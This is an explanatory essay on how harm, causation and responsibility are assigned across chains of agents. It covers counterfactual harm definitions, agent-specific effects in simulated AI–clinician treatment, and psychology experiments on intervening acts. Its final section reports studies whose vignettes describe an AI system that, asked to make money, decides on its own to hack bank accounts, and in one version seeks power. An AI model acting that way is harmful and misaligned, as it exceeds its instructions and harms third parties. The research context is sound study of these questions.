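When the outcome is uncertain, a modeller can average the harm over the possible contexts. With the earlier probabilities of attack, the expected harm of talking is between 0.29 and 0.30, the same range as under the formula of Richens and colleagues with silence as the default action. Their formula gives silence a harm of 0, but here its expected harm is between 0 and 0.01, because talking counts as an alternative to silence and the man might be the type who attacks only if *not* told.

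The choice of alternatives has a larger effect on the measured harm of the two medical treatments. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and never kills, while treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the rest. Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment and find that treatment 1 harms no patients and treatment 2 harms 10 per cent. Beckers and colleagues consider all three options, take being cured as the default, and get 16 per cent for treatment 1 and 20 per cent for treatment 2.

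On this analysis, treatment 2 causes the death of every patient it kills, including the half who would otherwise have died of the disease. Treatment 1 leaves 20 per cent of patients to die, and four fifths of them would have survived on treatment 2, so treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients (0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16). The other 4 per cent would have died under any option. If the effects of the treatments are independent, the same method implies that leaving everyone untreated harms 46 per cent of patients, since half would die and 92 per cent of those would have survived on at least one treatment.

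Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default action, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that people usually assess a medicine's harms against a placebo or no treatment. By that standard, a drug that helps some patients less than another drug would have is less beneficial for them, but not harmful.

Beckers and colleagues also allow a modeller to replace each probability with a weight, because people often ignore small familiar risks, such as a fatal car accident, and exaggerate frightening ones, such as terrorism. Suppose Anne thinks there is a 0.02 probability that someone will throw a flame onto her gasoline. Weighting could reduce her expected harm from 0.02 to 0 or increase it. People who fear arsonists more than careless smokers might give the malicious act more weight, and so assign Anne more harm in the case where Hart and Honoré's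 rule would excuse her.

### The golf clubs and the robber

Richens and colleagues argue that, under the definition, some harmless actions count as harmful. In one of their examples, Alice has no obligation to give Bob her golf clubs and decides not to. She does not know that Eve is planning to rob Bob. Eve robs him, but would not have dared if he had been holding a club.

Let G be 1 if Alice gives Bob the clubs and R be 1 if Eve robs him. Eve robs Bob exactly when Alice doesn't give him the clubs, so R = 1 − G. Suppose Bob's utility is 0 if he is robbed, 1 if he has no clubs and isn't robbed, and 2 if he has the clubs and isn't robbed. With a default utility of 1, Alice's refusal harms him by min(1, 2) − 0 = 1. Because of the default, this figure includes the robbery but not the lost value of the clubs. Eve also harms him by 1, since his utility would have been 1 without the robbery.

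Richens and colleagues think Alice merely failed to benefit Bob. Their formula gives her a harm of 0 because keeping the clubs is her default action. Beckers and colleagues accept that Alice harms Bob under their definition. They argue that causing Bob to be without golf clubs is different from causing a robbery, and that only the robbery takes him below his default. They do not blame Alice, and think their critics confuse harm with blame. Alice's obligations are the same whether or not Eve is nearby, so a default that depends on those obligations must give the same result in both cases.

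Neither verdict depends on Eve's freedom. If Eve were replaced by a vicious dog that a club would have kept away, both calculations would be the same. If Alice were instead a shop clerk who owed Bob the clubs, the formula of Richens and colleagues would give her a harm of 2, including the loss from the robbery, even though Eve's crime would be just as deliberate. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, Alice would presumably not be responsible for the robbery, whether or not she owed Bob the clubs.

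Carlson, Johansson and Risberg report in *Doing Harm* that Justin Klocksiem distinguishes between harm occurring and an agent *doing* harm. They raise three sets of problems for his approach.

The two sides also disagree about the case in which Alice steals from Bob and Eve then gives him the same amount. Richens and colleagues insist that the theft was harmful whatever Eve did afterwards. If the default is what Bob had at the start, H1 fails and Alice has not harmed him. To count a theft of $K as a harm of K, a modeller would have to set the default at least $K higher, which is hard to justify. Beckers and colleagues respond that calling the theft harmful makes sense here only as a moral judgment. Eve's later free act does prevent the theft from counting as a harm, but it does so by restoring Bob's position, as finding the same amount in the street would have done.

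### The drowning soldier

In another example from Richens and colleagues, a soldier is drowning and his officer has a responsibility to save him if he can. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. The first will shoot if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot if he does not. The officer stays on the bank and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

Let R be 1 if the officer attempts a rescue, S₁ and S₂ be 1 if the first and second sharpshooters fire, and D be 1 if the soldier dies. The equations are

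S₁ = R, S₂ = 1 − R and D = max(1 − R, S₁, S₂).

Under do(R = 1), the first sharpshooter fires and the soldier still dies. But the first sharpshooter did not fire in the actual case, so a modeller can hold S₁ at 0. Under do(R = 1, S₁ = 0), nobody fires and the soldier lives, so the officer's inaction is a cause of the death. With any default above the utility of dying, the officer has harmed the soldier. The harm is also strict, since a rescue attempt would have left the soldier no worse off than he actually was.

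Richens and colleagues consider this plainly wrong, because nothing the officer could have done would have saved the soldier. With a rescue attempt as the default action, their own definition gives different answers according to which of the officer's influences the modeller blocks:

| Influence of the officer's choice that the modeller blocks | Who fires after a rescue attempt | Soldier | Harm by the officer |
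|---|---|---|---|
| none | first sharpshooter | dies | 0 |
| on both sharpshooters | second sharpshooter | dies | 0 |
| on the first only | nobody | lives | 1 |
| on the second only | both | dies | 0 |

They regard the first two rows as the relevant ones. In their view, applying the rival definition amounts to checking every selection of paths and using the one that gives the most harm.

The example has a flaw in its equations, which make the soldier die whenever the officer stays on the bank. The fatal shot therefore makes no difference to whether he lives, and the man who shot him did no harm under either definition. Adding a variable for death by drowning lets a modeller hold fixed that the soldier did not drown. The shot then counts as a cause of his death, and so does the officer's inaction.

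Beckers and colleagues respond only with a simpler example. An officer must decide whether to order two soldiers to shoot someone, but one soldier is a spy who will do the opposite of what he is told, so one of them will kill the victim either way. It sounds right to say the officer caused the death if he gave the order, but much less so if he did not. They regard this as a general problem about causation that carries over to a theory of harm, and suggest that one could appeal to the difference in norms between giving an order to shoot and not giving one.

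That appeal works in their story but not for the drowning soldier. Suppose we treat not shooting as typical for everyone, whatever the equations imply. The witness against the officer who gave the order is a world in which he does not give it and nobody fires, which is more normal than the actual world. The witness against the officer who gave no order requires him to give one, so it is not at least as normal as the actual world. But the drowning soldier's officer had a duty to attempt a rescue. The witness against him is a world in which he attempts the rescue and nobody fires, which is more normal than the actual world, so he remains a cause of the death.

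### How much freedom the modeller has

Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who can choose both the default action and the causal paths can tailor the result, and that their critics offer no systematic way to make either choice. Richens and colleagues reply that these choices define the question. A researcher measuring a treatment's effect also has to specify what to compare it with and which paths to include, and the default utility is the same kind of input. Moral philosophers have a similar dispute. Alastair Norcross holds that claims about harm can only compare an act with particular alternatives, while Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defends the standard view that an act can simply harm someone.

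Choosing a default utility also takes judgment, because Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for it. They think reasonable people can disagree, for example about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending their life, and they leave the factors that determine the default to future work. Philosophers have not agreed on a baseline that Beckers and colleagues could adopt. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, describe various well-known proposals as seriously problematic.

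A modeller also has to decide which alternatives were possible. Suppose a woman breaks a drowning swimmer's arm while pulling him from a river. If the model contains no way of saving him without the injury, the rescue does not harm him. If it does, the verdict depends on whether the default is that he survives unhurt or that he has no better chance of survival than if he were left to drown.

Still, a default utility gives the modeller less freedom than default actions and paths do. In the tip-off example, a modeller who can choose default actions and paths separately for the informant and the attacker can conclude that both harmed the victim, that neither did, or that either one alone did. A modeller who can choose only the default utility must conclude that both did or that neither did. Lowering the default far enough to imply that the informant did no harm therefore implies the same about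 the attacker.

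## Measuring the part of an effect that passes through other agents

Both definitions of harm give the informant a single number, from which a reader can't tell that all of her influence on the victim passes through the attacker. Path-specific harm can exclude the part of an effect that passes through another agent, and *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) measures that part. It is the whole effect in the tip-off, and zero in the gasoline story if Bob would have thrown his cigarette anyway. The measure therefore depends on whether the first act influenced the second agent's decision, but not on whether he decided freely.

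### Three worlds

The setting is a multi-agent Markov decision process. At each step, several agents observe the current state and choose their actions, and the state and actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. An agent's policy gives the probability of each of its actions in each state. The structural causal model of this process has an endogenous variable for every state and action, each with its own exogenous "noise" variable to represent chance.

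To find how much of an action's effect passes through a chosen group of agents, one compares three worlds:

- In the alternative world, the first agent acts differently and everyone responds.
- In the actual world, the first agent acts as it did and everyone responds.
- In the mixed world, the first agent acts as it did, but the chosen agents later do what they did in the alternative world. All other agents do what they did in the actual world.

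Let *a* be the alternative action, *a\** the actual one and N the chosen group. The effect on an outcome *y* is

effect through N = P(*y* under do(A = *a\**) and I) − P(*y* under do(A = *a\**)),

where I is the set of interventions that fixes everyone's later actions as in the mixed world. To analyse a particular case after the event, one also conditions both probabilities on everything that happened.

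Suppose an AI recommends a treatment for a patient at each of two steps. A clinician ignores the recommendations and takes over only if the patient is critical. At the first step the patient is not critical, so the patient gets the AI's choice, drug C, which leaves the patient stable. Drug E would have made the patient critical. At the second step the AI recommends a weak treatment whether the patient is stable or critical, but the clinician gives a strong one when taking over. A stable patient survives with probability 0.2 on the weak treatment and 0.9 on the strong one. For a critical patient, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.7.

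| World | First drug | Patient at step two | Treatment at step two | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alternative | E | critical | strong | 0.7 |
| actual | C | stable | weak | 0.2 |
| mixed | C | stable | strong | 0.9 |

Drug E would have raised the probability of survival by 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The effect through the clinician is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. This is larger than the total effect because E itself harms the patient and helps only by alarming the clinician. An auditor who looked only at the total effect might wrongly conclude that E was the better drug.

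### Why blocking an edge gives a different answer

Isolating the clinician's part by blocking edges instead would miss the clinician's response to the worse condition that E would have produced. The clinician would see that the AI had recommended E, while the patient's condition developed as it did under C. This clinician ignores recommendations and would still see a stable patient, so nothing would change and the measured effect would be 0.

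Unblocking the edge from the drug to the patient's condition restores that response but also includes the damage the drug does, so the result is the total effect, 0.5. For a clinician who never takes over, the same calculation gives 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, even though this clinician does nothing. The agent-specific effect is correctly 0 in that case, because the clinician behaves the same way in all three worlds.

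Ordinary path-specific effects compare only two worlds, so they cannot express this quantity. Triantafyllou and colleagues define a more general version that can express it, and show that this version includes ordinary path-specific effects.

### The assumption about noise

Observed frequencies do not determine an agent-specific effect, and in general neither do experiments, because different equations can fit the same frequencies. For the same reason, the informant's probability of making the difference could only be narrowed to between 0.29 and 0.30.

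Triantafyllou and colleagues get a definite answer by assuming noise monotonicity, which means that each variable's possible values can be ordered so that, with the same inputs, a larger noise value never produces a lower-ranked result. For the hostile man, this implies that nobody would attack if not told but refrain if told, so the probability that the tip made the difference is exactly 0.29. Any Markov decision process has a causal model that satisfies the assumption, so observed frequencies can never refute it.

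The estimation method draws noise values consistent with what happened, uses them to run the alternative world, and records what the chosen agents do there. It then reruns the case with the same noise, the original first action and the recorded responses. The estimate is the share of reruns that end in the outcome, minus 1 if the outcome actually occurred.

### The simulated hospital

In the main experiment, an AI recommends one of eight treatments for a patient with sepsis in each round, and a clinician can override it. They succeed if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier. The experimenters trained the AI on slightly wrong probabilities, so it overrated antibiotics and underrated vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. A parameter for the clinician's trust determines how often the clinician accepts the AI's recommendation.

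Researchers simulated 100 cases of failed treatment at each level of trust. They found 9,197 alternative actions that would each have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8 if a single agent had taken that action instead. Much of the benefit often came from the other agent's response. With trust at 0.6, the effect through the clinician exceeded 0.75 for nearly 40 per cent of the AI's alternative actions.

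The average effect through the clinician fell as trust rose and reached zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation. The path-specific measure was still positive at that point, the same fault as in the two-step example. The simulator gives only probabilities, so these results depend on an assumed ordering of the variables' values. Five other randomly chosen sets of orderings produced similar patterns.

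The results were less reassuring in a separate test, where six agents moved through a network and the experimenters could check the estimates against the true causal model. Small errors in the agents' assumed policies had little effect on the estimates, but a wrong ordering could change them considerably.

### Dividing the effect between agents and states

The group's later paper divides the whole effect of an action between the agents' responses and the changes in their environment. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove that

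total effect = effect through all agents − reverse state-specific effect.

The reverse state-specific effect is the change in the outcome if the agents respond to the alternative action but the environment does not. In the two-step example it is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and subtracting it from the agents' part gives the total effect, 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. With everyone's later actions held fixed, drug E changes survival by 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. Adding this to the agents' part gives 0.6 instead of 0.5, because the strong treatment helps a stable patient more than a critical one.

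The theorem gets the right total by measuring the agents' part first. One could equally start with the environment, which would assign −0.1 to the environment and 0.6 to the agents. In the gasoline story, suppose Bob throws his cigarette only because he sees gasoline. The fire requires both the gasoline and his response, so whichever part one measures first accounts for the whole effect. The published formula therefore attributes 100 per cent of the effect to Bob's response, but the opposite order would attribute it all to the gasoline.

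Triantafyllou and colleagues then divide the agents' part among individual agents using the Shapley value. They divide the environment's part among the states in proportion to how much knowing each state's noise would reduce uncertainty about that part.

In one simulated case, treatment failed after a clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. Giving vasopressors instead would have succeeded with probability 0.82. Of the effect of changing the treatment, 45.6 per cent passed through the later responses of the AI and the clinician, and 54.4 per cent through the patient's condition.

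In another experiment, a language model, the planner, instructed two software agents that collected and delivered objects. When the experimenters made one of them pick up a different object, the planner responded by sending it to a different destination. The planner's individual score was still zero because its instructions affected the result only through the agents that carried them out, and the agent that made the delivery received the whole score. By the same calculation, if an informant tells a gang leader where the victim is and the leader orders a henchman to attack, the henchman gets the agents' whole share of the effect and the leader gets none, a division of responsibility that few courts would accept.

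### Actions that were themselves responses

In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, members of the same group had earlier asked which actions in a sequence count as actual causes when each agent sees only part of the situation. An agent's information state is whatever it bases its decision on.

The definition starts with a smallest set of actions that would have prevented the outcome if they had all been different. An action in this set is part of the cause if its agent had the same information in the actual world and in the witness. If the information differs, the action is only a contingency, a circumstance that the modeller fixes to show that the other actions in the set are a cause.

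In one example, an assassin poisons a victim's water at the first opportunity and would have done so at the second if it were not already poisoned. The victim survives only if the assassin poisons the water at neither opportunity. A but-for test applied to sets of actions therefore makes the assassin's later restraint part of the cause of death, which is absurd. Under the new definition, the restraint is a contingency because it was a response to the earlier poisoning, and only the poisoning is a cause.

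In another example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine. If the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition still counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because a modeller can change that choice while keeping the poison fixed in the wine. The new definition doesn't, because changing the assassin's action alone is enough to save the victim.

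It does not exonerate the informant or Anne, though, because the tip, the attack, the spill and the throw are all but-for causes, so each is still a cause by itself. An adaptable second agent helps exonerate the first only if the second would have brought about the harm whatever the first had done.

The paper also redefines the degree of responsibility as a weighted average over all the causes and their witnesses. With equal weights, the informant and the attacker get 1/2 each, as do Anne and Bob. The new formula ignores contingencies that consist of the agent's own actions, so the assassin's degree of responsibility stays at 1. Under the older measure, it drops to 1/2 merely because he was ready to try again.

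These differences affected the results when the group tested the definitions on a team version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. In half of the games where the two agents took 12 actions between them, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition treated at least two responses as parts of causes. Correcting such errors changed the agents' combined degrees of responsibility by a maximum of 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the formula.

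Finding the causes by brute force takes a lot of computation. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) presents a search method that found the exact degrees of responsibility for ten-card games of Euchre in at most 420,000 simulated steps, where a full search could take more than 10 billion. When the noise was unknown, however, even unlimited computation could not always recover the right degrees.

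Other researchers divide responsibility by what each agent could have prevented, without relying on actual causes. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, consider two driverless cars that approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If it had braked, the first car would have stopped with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4. Their Shapley formula gives the first car a responsibility of 0.64 and the second 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is the probability that they would have crashed even if both had braked. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalize moral responsibility.

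### The first step or the last

Developers of AI agents face a similar problem when a long run fails and they want to know which step to fix. One rule in use selects the first step in the chain, and another selects the last.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) redraws the decision at one step from the same policy, reruns everything after it, and measures how the probability of failure changes. Early steps can show an effect only because the rerun also redraws the later decisions. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which redrawing makes a detectable difference. Shah has so far validated the method only on artificial models with known answers.

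Shah's rule is for the steps of one AI agent, but it can also be applied to the tip-off. If the hostile man is certain to attack once he knows the address, redrawing his decision changes nothing, and the blame falls on the informant, provided she might have kept quiet. If he attacks with probability 0.30, redrawing his decision usually prevents the attack, so the blame falls on him. Under this rule, unlike the but-for test, chance in the second decision breaks the causal chain. It would also do so if the attacker were an unreliable machine, and it would excuse someone who had bribed the man.

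The other rule assigns blame to the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, report that some methods adopt this definition but have a language model guess from a transcript which step meets it. In our stories, the rule would assign blame to Anne rather than Bob and to the informant rather than the attacker, however free the second agent was.

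Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to rerun the agent from a saved state instead, and to measure whether the rerun is faithful. In their test, they restored saved copies at 24 points in a simulated task where tools failed at random. The copies always matched one another, but they diverged from the original run at 9 points when the failure rate was 5 per cent and at 20 points when it was 20 per cent. The saved state had left out the position of the random-number generator, and restoring that too removed every divergence. Comparing three worlds requires the same care, because it assumes that all three share the same noise.

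### Whether to charge the first agent

In the table below, the effect is the difference that the first agent's restraint would have made to the victim's safety.

| Case | Total effect | Effect through the second agent | Does Hart and Honoré's rule break the chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne, with careless Bob, who throws anyway | 1 | 0 | no |
| Anne, with malicious Bob, who throws anyway | 1 | 0 | yes |
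| Anne, with malicious Bob, who throws only because of the gasoline | 1 | 1 | yes |
| tip to a man already hostile | 1 | 1 | yes, if the tip is only an opportunity |
| bribe or threat to make a man attack | 1 | 1 | no |

An effect of 1 or 0 through the second agent is compatible with either legal answer. For example, a lawyer could cite an effect of 1 to show that the informant did nothing directly to the victim, and a prosecutor could cite the same figure against the briber as proof that the bribe worked.

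Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest one way to turn a measured share of an effect into blame. In the case of the failed ventilation, people might expect the clinician to foresee how a treatment affects the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI will respond. They would then blame the clinician for 73.5 per cent of the total effect and exclude the 26.5 per cent that passed through the AI. As with Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, this reduction would disappear once the clinician could predict the AI's response.

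They also propose measuring the harm that an action does through particular agents. Someone would still have to decide whether to count that harm in full, at a discount or not at all. They want evidence that the results agree with human intuitions and norms before anyone uses agent-specific effects in a field such as healthcare.

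## How people judge chains that contain a free choice

Hart and Honoré offered their rule partly as a description of how ordinary people talk about causes. Psychologists can test that description. They usually give participants a short story in which one person acts, something else happens and harm follows, and ask how far each person caused the harm. They vary the later event to see whether this changes the first person's rating.

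Malicious Bob acts freely, he does something wrong, and Anne could hardly have expected it. Any of these could lower people's ratings of her, and the accounts disagree about which should matter.

| Account | Does it matter that the later act was wrong? | That it was free? | That it was hard to foresee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern–Pearl definition | no | no | no |
| Halpern and Hitchcock, on whether Anne is a cause | no | no | no |
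| Halpern and Hitchcock, on how good a cause she is | yes | no | yes, if it was also unusual |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame | no | no | yes |
| Friedenberg and Halpern's shares of blame | no | yes, compared with an act under threat | yes |
| Hart and Honoré's rule on voluntary acts | no | yes | no |

An experiment therefore supports the legal rule only if freedom lowers the rating of the first agent while wrongfulness and foreseeability stay the same.

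### Voluntary acts and physical events

In experiments from 2007 and 2010, Denis Hilton, John McClure and Robbie Sutton studied which event in a causal chain people prefer as an explanation of the outcome. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024) reports that people preferred voluntary actions to physical causes, as Hart and Honoré had predicted. In Hart and Honoré's bracken fire, this preference should lead people to choose the second person's oil over the first person's cigarette, but to choose the cigarette if the wind fans the flames instead.

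People therefore prefer different explanations in cases with the same equations. But someone who prefers the oil as an explanation may still think the cigarette was a cause. Ratings of each event are more informative here, and *Judgments of cause and blame* (Lagnado and Channon, 2008) collected them for the key events in sequences that ended badly. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports that, in that study, intentional and foreseeable actions got higher ratings for both cause and blame than unintentional actions or physical events. Halpern and Hitchcock's grading can produce this pattern because it treats intended harm as the least normal conduct and therefore the best cause.

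These ratings are of the intentional act itself, but the legal rule concerns the act before it. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) reviews chain experiments about the earlier act, going back to 1981. People rated the first agent as less of a cause when the second acted voluntarily rather than involuntarily. The legal rule predicts this result, and Friedenberg and Halpern's shares of blame are the only formal measure in the table that could produce it. However, a person who acts involuntarily usually does nothing wrong, so some of the difference might be due to wrongdoing rather than voluntariness.

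### Later wrongdoing

In Carter v. Towne (1870), the defendant had sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it in a place they knew the child could reach, and the child found it and was injured. The court held that the seller was not the cause because the mother and aunt had been negligent. They had no wish to exploit the sale, so Hart and Honoré's rule on voluntary acts doesn't explain the decision. The decision fits what Kominsky and colleagues call causal superseding, in which one person's violation of a norm lowers people's ratings of someone else's contribution.

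In one experiment, 60 participants read about Sue, who buys the left half of a pair of bookends, and Bill, who either buys or steals the right half from a friend. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each person caused the two of them to own the pair. Bill's average rating was 4.80 when he bought his half and 5.97 when he stole it. Sue did the same thing in both versions, but her average rating fell from 4.40 to 3.37 when Bill stole his half.

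People might have lowered Sue's rating because they wanted to excuse her from a bad outcome. To test this, Kominsky and colleagues gave 120 participants a story in which Billy and Suzy log on to a central computer at the same moment, and this unexpectedly deletes some emails. Billy either has permission to log on at that time or does not. Even when the deleted emails contained viruses, so that nobody needed an excuse, Suzy's rating was 4.27 if Billy had permission and 2.90 if he did not.

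The last two experiments varied whether both events were necessary for the outcome. In one, with 240 participants, Billy and Suzy set off a motion detector by arriving at the office at 9 a.m. In some versions, Billy's employer has forbidden him to come then. In the other experiment, with 120 participants, Alex wins a game through a coin flip and a roll of two dice. Depending on the version, the dice must total more than 2, which is very likely, or more than 11, which is very unlikely.

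| Rated cause | What the outcome required | Rating if the other event was normal | Rating if the other event was abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's arrival | both arrivals | 4.11 | 2.46 |
| Suzy's arrival | either arrival | 4.62 | 4.53 |
| the coin flip | both coin and dice | 5.19 | 2.88 |
| the coin flip | either coin or dice | 4.27 | 4.46 |

An abnormal event lowered people's rating of the other cause only when the outcome required both. Kominsky and colleagues explain this by what they call counterfactual sufficiency. In their account, people imagine the cause they are judging happening again, let the other events vary, and check whether the outcome still follows. People are more likely to imagine those other events going normally than abnormally.

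Let *p* be the probability that the other event occurs in an imagined case. If the outcome requires both events, the first is sufficient for it with probability *p*. If either is enough, the first is sufficient whatever *p* is. In the dice case, *p* is 35/36 when the total must exceed 2 and 1/36 when it must exceed 11. There is no such figure for Billy, but people presumably find it easier to imagine him staying away when his employer has told him to.

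Halpern and Hitchcock's account only partly predicts the effect. In the witness for Sue's purchase, she buys nothing and Bill still gets his half, as he actually did. Whether he bought or stole it therefore doesn't affect whether she is a cause. But their grading of causes does predict superseding, because a witness with a theft is less normal than one with a purchase.

The grading also explains why Suzy's rating doesn't fall when either arrival is enough for the outcome. To make the outcome depend on her, a modeller has to remove Billy's arrival too, so her witness no longer contains his violation. If anything, her rating should rise, because Billy's absence is more normal when his employer has told him to stay away. It did not rise, which fits counterfactual sufficiency slightly better than the grading.

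Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility gives the wrong pattern of judgments because it ignores how normal the other event is. Kominsky and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual sufficiency doesn't explain why Bill's own rating rises when he steals.

Superseding does not depend on the intervening agent's freedom. Billy arrives of his own accord whether or not his employer has forbidden it, and superseding also occurs with dice, which make no choices. The fire in the gasoline story also requires both acts, so Anne's rating should fall as Bob's conduct gets worse. It should fall in the same way if a freak lightning strike replaces Bob's act.

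### Determined agents and robust causes

Another explanation is that the outcome depends less on the first agent when the second is determined to bring it about. If malicious Bob would have fetched his own gasoline, the fire hardly depended on Anne's spill. Careless Bob did not want a fire, so he would not have looked for fuel. A cause is robust if it would still produce its effect under many different background conditions. People who want a particular result tend to be robust causes of it because they adapt to obstacles.

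Suppose the man in the tip-off is determined enough that he would certainly succeed with the address and would find his victim with probability 0.8 without it. The tip raises the probability of harm by 0.2, compared with 0.29 for the less determined man in the earlier calculation. So blameworthiness, on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, would be lower for the informant who helped the more dangerous man.

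Counterfactual sufficiency predicts the opposite. Harm more reliably follows a tip to a determined man, so that tip should count as more of a cause. An experiment that varied only the attacker's determination could distinguish between the two explanations.

In *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues (2020) tested a related claim, that people hold an agent more responsible for an outcome when the agent's own act was a robust cause of it. In their first experiment, 102 participants watched a player throw a dart that earned one, two or three dice, depending on which band of the board it hit. The player won if the dice totalled at least six. Among winners, responsibility ratings rose with the number of dice but did not depend on how close the dart was to the centre within each band. However, more dice also meant a higher chance of winning, so probability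 alone could explain this result.

Their third experiment held the overall probability of success fixed. Job candidates prepared for an exam on one of two topics without knowing which would come up. Candidates who spent three days studying both topics had a 50 per cent chance of passing either way. Those who spent the three days on one topic had a 70 per cent chance if it came up and a 30 per cent chance if it did not, which averages to 50 per cent if the two topics are equally likely. The 20 participants rated successful candidates' responsibility for passing at 69.8 out of 100 when they had studied both topics and 52.8 when they had studied only the one that came up.

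The same participants then rated the candidates again after reading that the head of recruitment had overruled a computer's random selection and chosen the topic personally, and the candidates' ratings fell. This suggests that a later person's choice lowers an earlier agent's responsibility even when the choice is not a crime, but the evidence is weak because overruling the computer was irregular and everyone gave these ratings second. The fall was also not significantly larger for candidates who had depended on the choice of topic, although one might expect it to be if robustness explained the fall.

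In a fourth experiment, with 60 students, the ratings depended on whether the question asked about responsibility or causation. Participants again rated candidates who had studied both topics as more responsible for passing, but they rated studying as more of a cause of success when candidates had studied only the right topic (76.4 to 63.6). Grinfeld and colleagues suggest that people judge responsibility from what the agent could know beforehand, and causal strength from what actually happened. Chockler and Halpern separate blame from responsibility in much the same way. People who give an informant a low "responsibility" rating may therefore still regard the tip as a cause.

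### What the first agent could foresee

Each added link in a chain is another place where it might fail. If each link holds with probability 0.8, a chain of three leads to the harm with probability of about 0.51. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame would therefore be lower for the longer chain than for a single link, whether the links were people or machines.

*A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment*, by Neele Engelmann and Michael Waldmann, reports three experiments, with 1,302 participants in total, that varied the number and strength of the links between an act and its outcome. Longer chains and weaker links led to more lenient judgments, and the crucial factor was how foreseeable the outcome seemed. The effects were small once the experiments controlled for factors that earlier studies had confounded. Engelmann's thesis, *The role of causal representations in moral judgment*,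 proposes that people see a chain as a weaker connection than a direct cause, so they think the agent was less able to foresee the outcome and judge the agent less harshly. Carro and Lagnado note that this leniency toward more distant agents tends to disappear when people think the links are strong enough.

Cheung and colleagues studied chains in which the later act is free, wrongful and expected. In their story, based loosely on an English murder case, Adam instructs Ben to attack Veronica, who dies. Ben says he would not have attacked her without the instructions. The 90 participants gave Ben an average of 89.9 out of 100 for causal responsibility and Adam 75.0. Adam's high rating fits Hart and Honoré's view, since he procured the attack, but it also fits the view that a foreseeable act does little to reduce the responsibility of the person who acted before it.

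In a second study, with 99 participants, some read a version in which Veronica survives with a damaged leg and later dies in a fall caused by the injury. Participants rated both men as less causally responsible than in the original story, and thought the men were less able to foresee the death. All average ratings stayed above 75.

The third study is a better test of the legal rule. Cheung and colleagues varied whether Adam asked Ben to kill or only "rough up" Veronica, and whether Ben killed her deliberately or by accident. If Adam asked only for a beating and Ben decided to kill her, a lawyer could argue that Ben's free decision broke the chain, but the lawyer could not argue this if Ben killed her by accident.

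The 136 participants did not make this distinction. When Adam had asked for a killing, his average rating was 88.9 and Ben's was 91.8, a difference that was not significant. When Adam had asked only for a beating, his rating was 80.3 and Ben's was 95.4. Whether Ben meant to kill did not significantly affect the gap between their ratings. The gap therefore depended on the first agent's intention rather than the second's, which is the reverse of what the legal rule implies.

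Cheung and colleagues attribute the lower rating for Adam to foreseeability, since someone who has ordered a death can more easily foresee it. Adam's intention changes along with foreseeability in their design, so they cannot separate the two effects. They conclude that relatively unforeseeable later causes weaken the chain without breaking it.

### A human and an AI in the same chain

Carro and Lagnado replaced one of the two people with an AI system, which raises the question of whether people treat it as an intervening agent or as an instrument. In all five studies, British and American participants read about hacked accounts at a bank. They rated each party from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and ability to foresee the outcome, and estimated how likely the outcome would have been without that party.

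The 50 participants in the first study read that a user had asked an AI system to "generate money quickly" and that the system decided on its own to hack accounts. On average, they rated the AI 80.4 for causation and 78.4 for blame, and the user 42.2 and 45.0. In explaining their answers, 26 per cent of responses mentioned intention or foreseeability, 20 per cent autonomy and 18 per cent the violation of a norm.

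The second study, with 159 participants, compared three levels of AI agency. At the low level, a malicious user told the AI to get money by breaking into the bank. The medium level repeated the first study. At the high level, the user only mentioned his political ambitions, and the AI set out to gain power and chose hacking as the means. Participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI at the low level (82.0 to 62.2), but rated the AI higher at the medium level (79.5 to 50.9). The ratings at the high level were almost the same as at the medium level (78.1 to 48.0), so participants did not treat the AI as more of a cause when it also chose its own goal.

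People therefore seem to treat the AI more like an instrument when it carries out a criminal instruction, and more like an agent when it chooses the crime itself. But the AI's rating is still fairly high in the first case, and the user's is still about 50 out of 100 in the second, whereas a legal break in the chain would reduce the user's to zero.

In the third study, 160 participants read versions of the low and medium stories with the roles reversed, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking.

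| Instructor | Hacker | Who chose the crime | Instructor's causal rating | Hacker's causal rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| human | AI | instructor | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| human | AI | hacker | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| AI | human | instructor | 56.3 | 84.4 |
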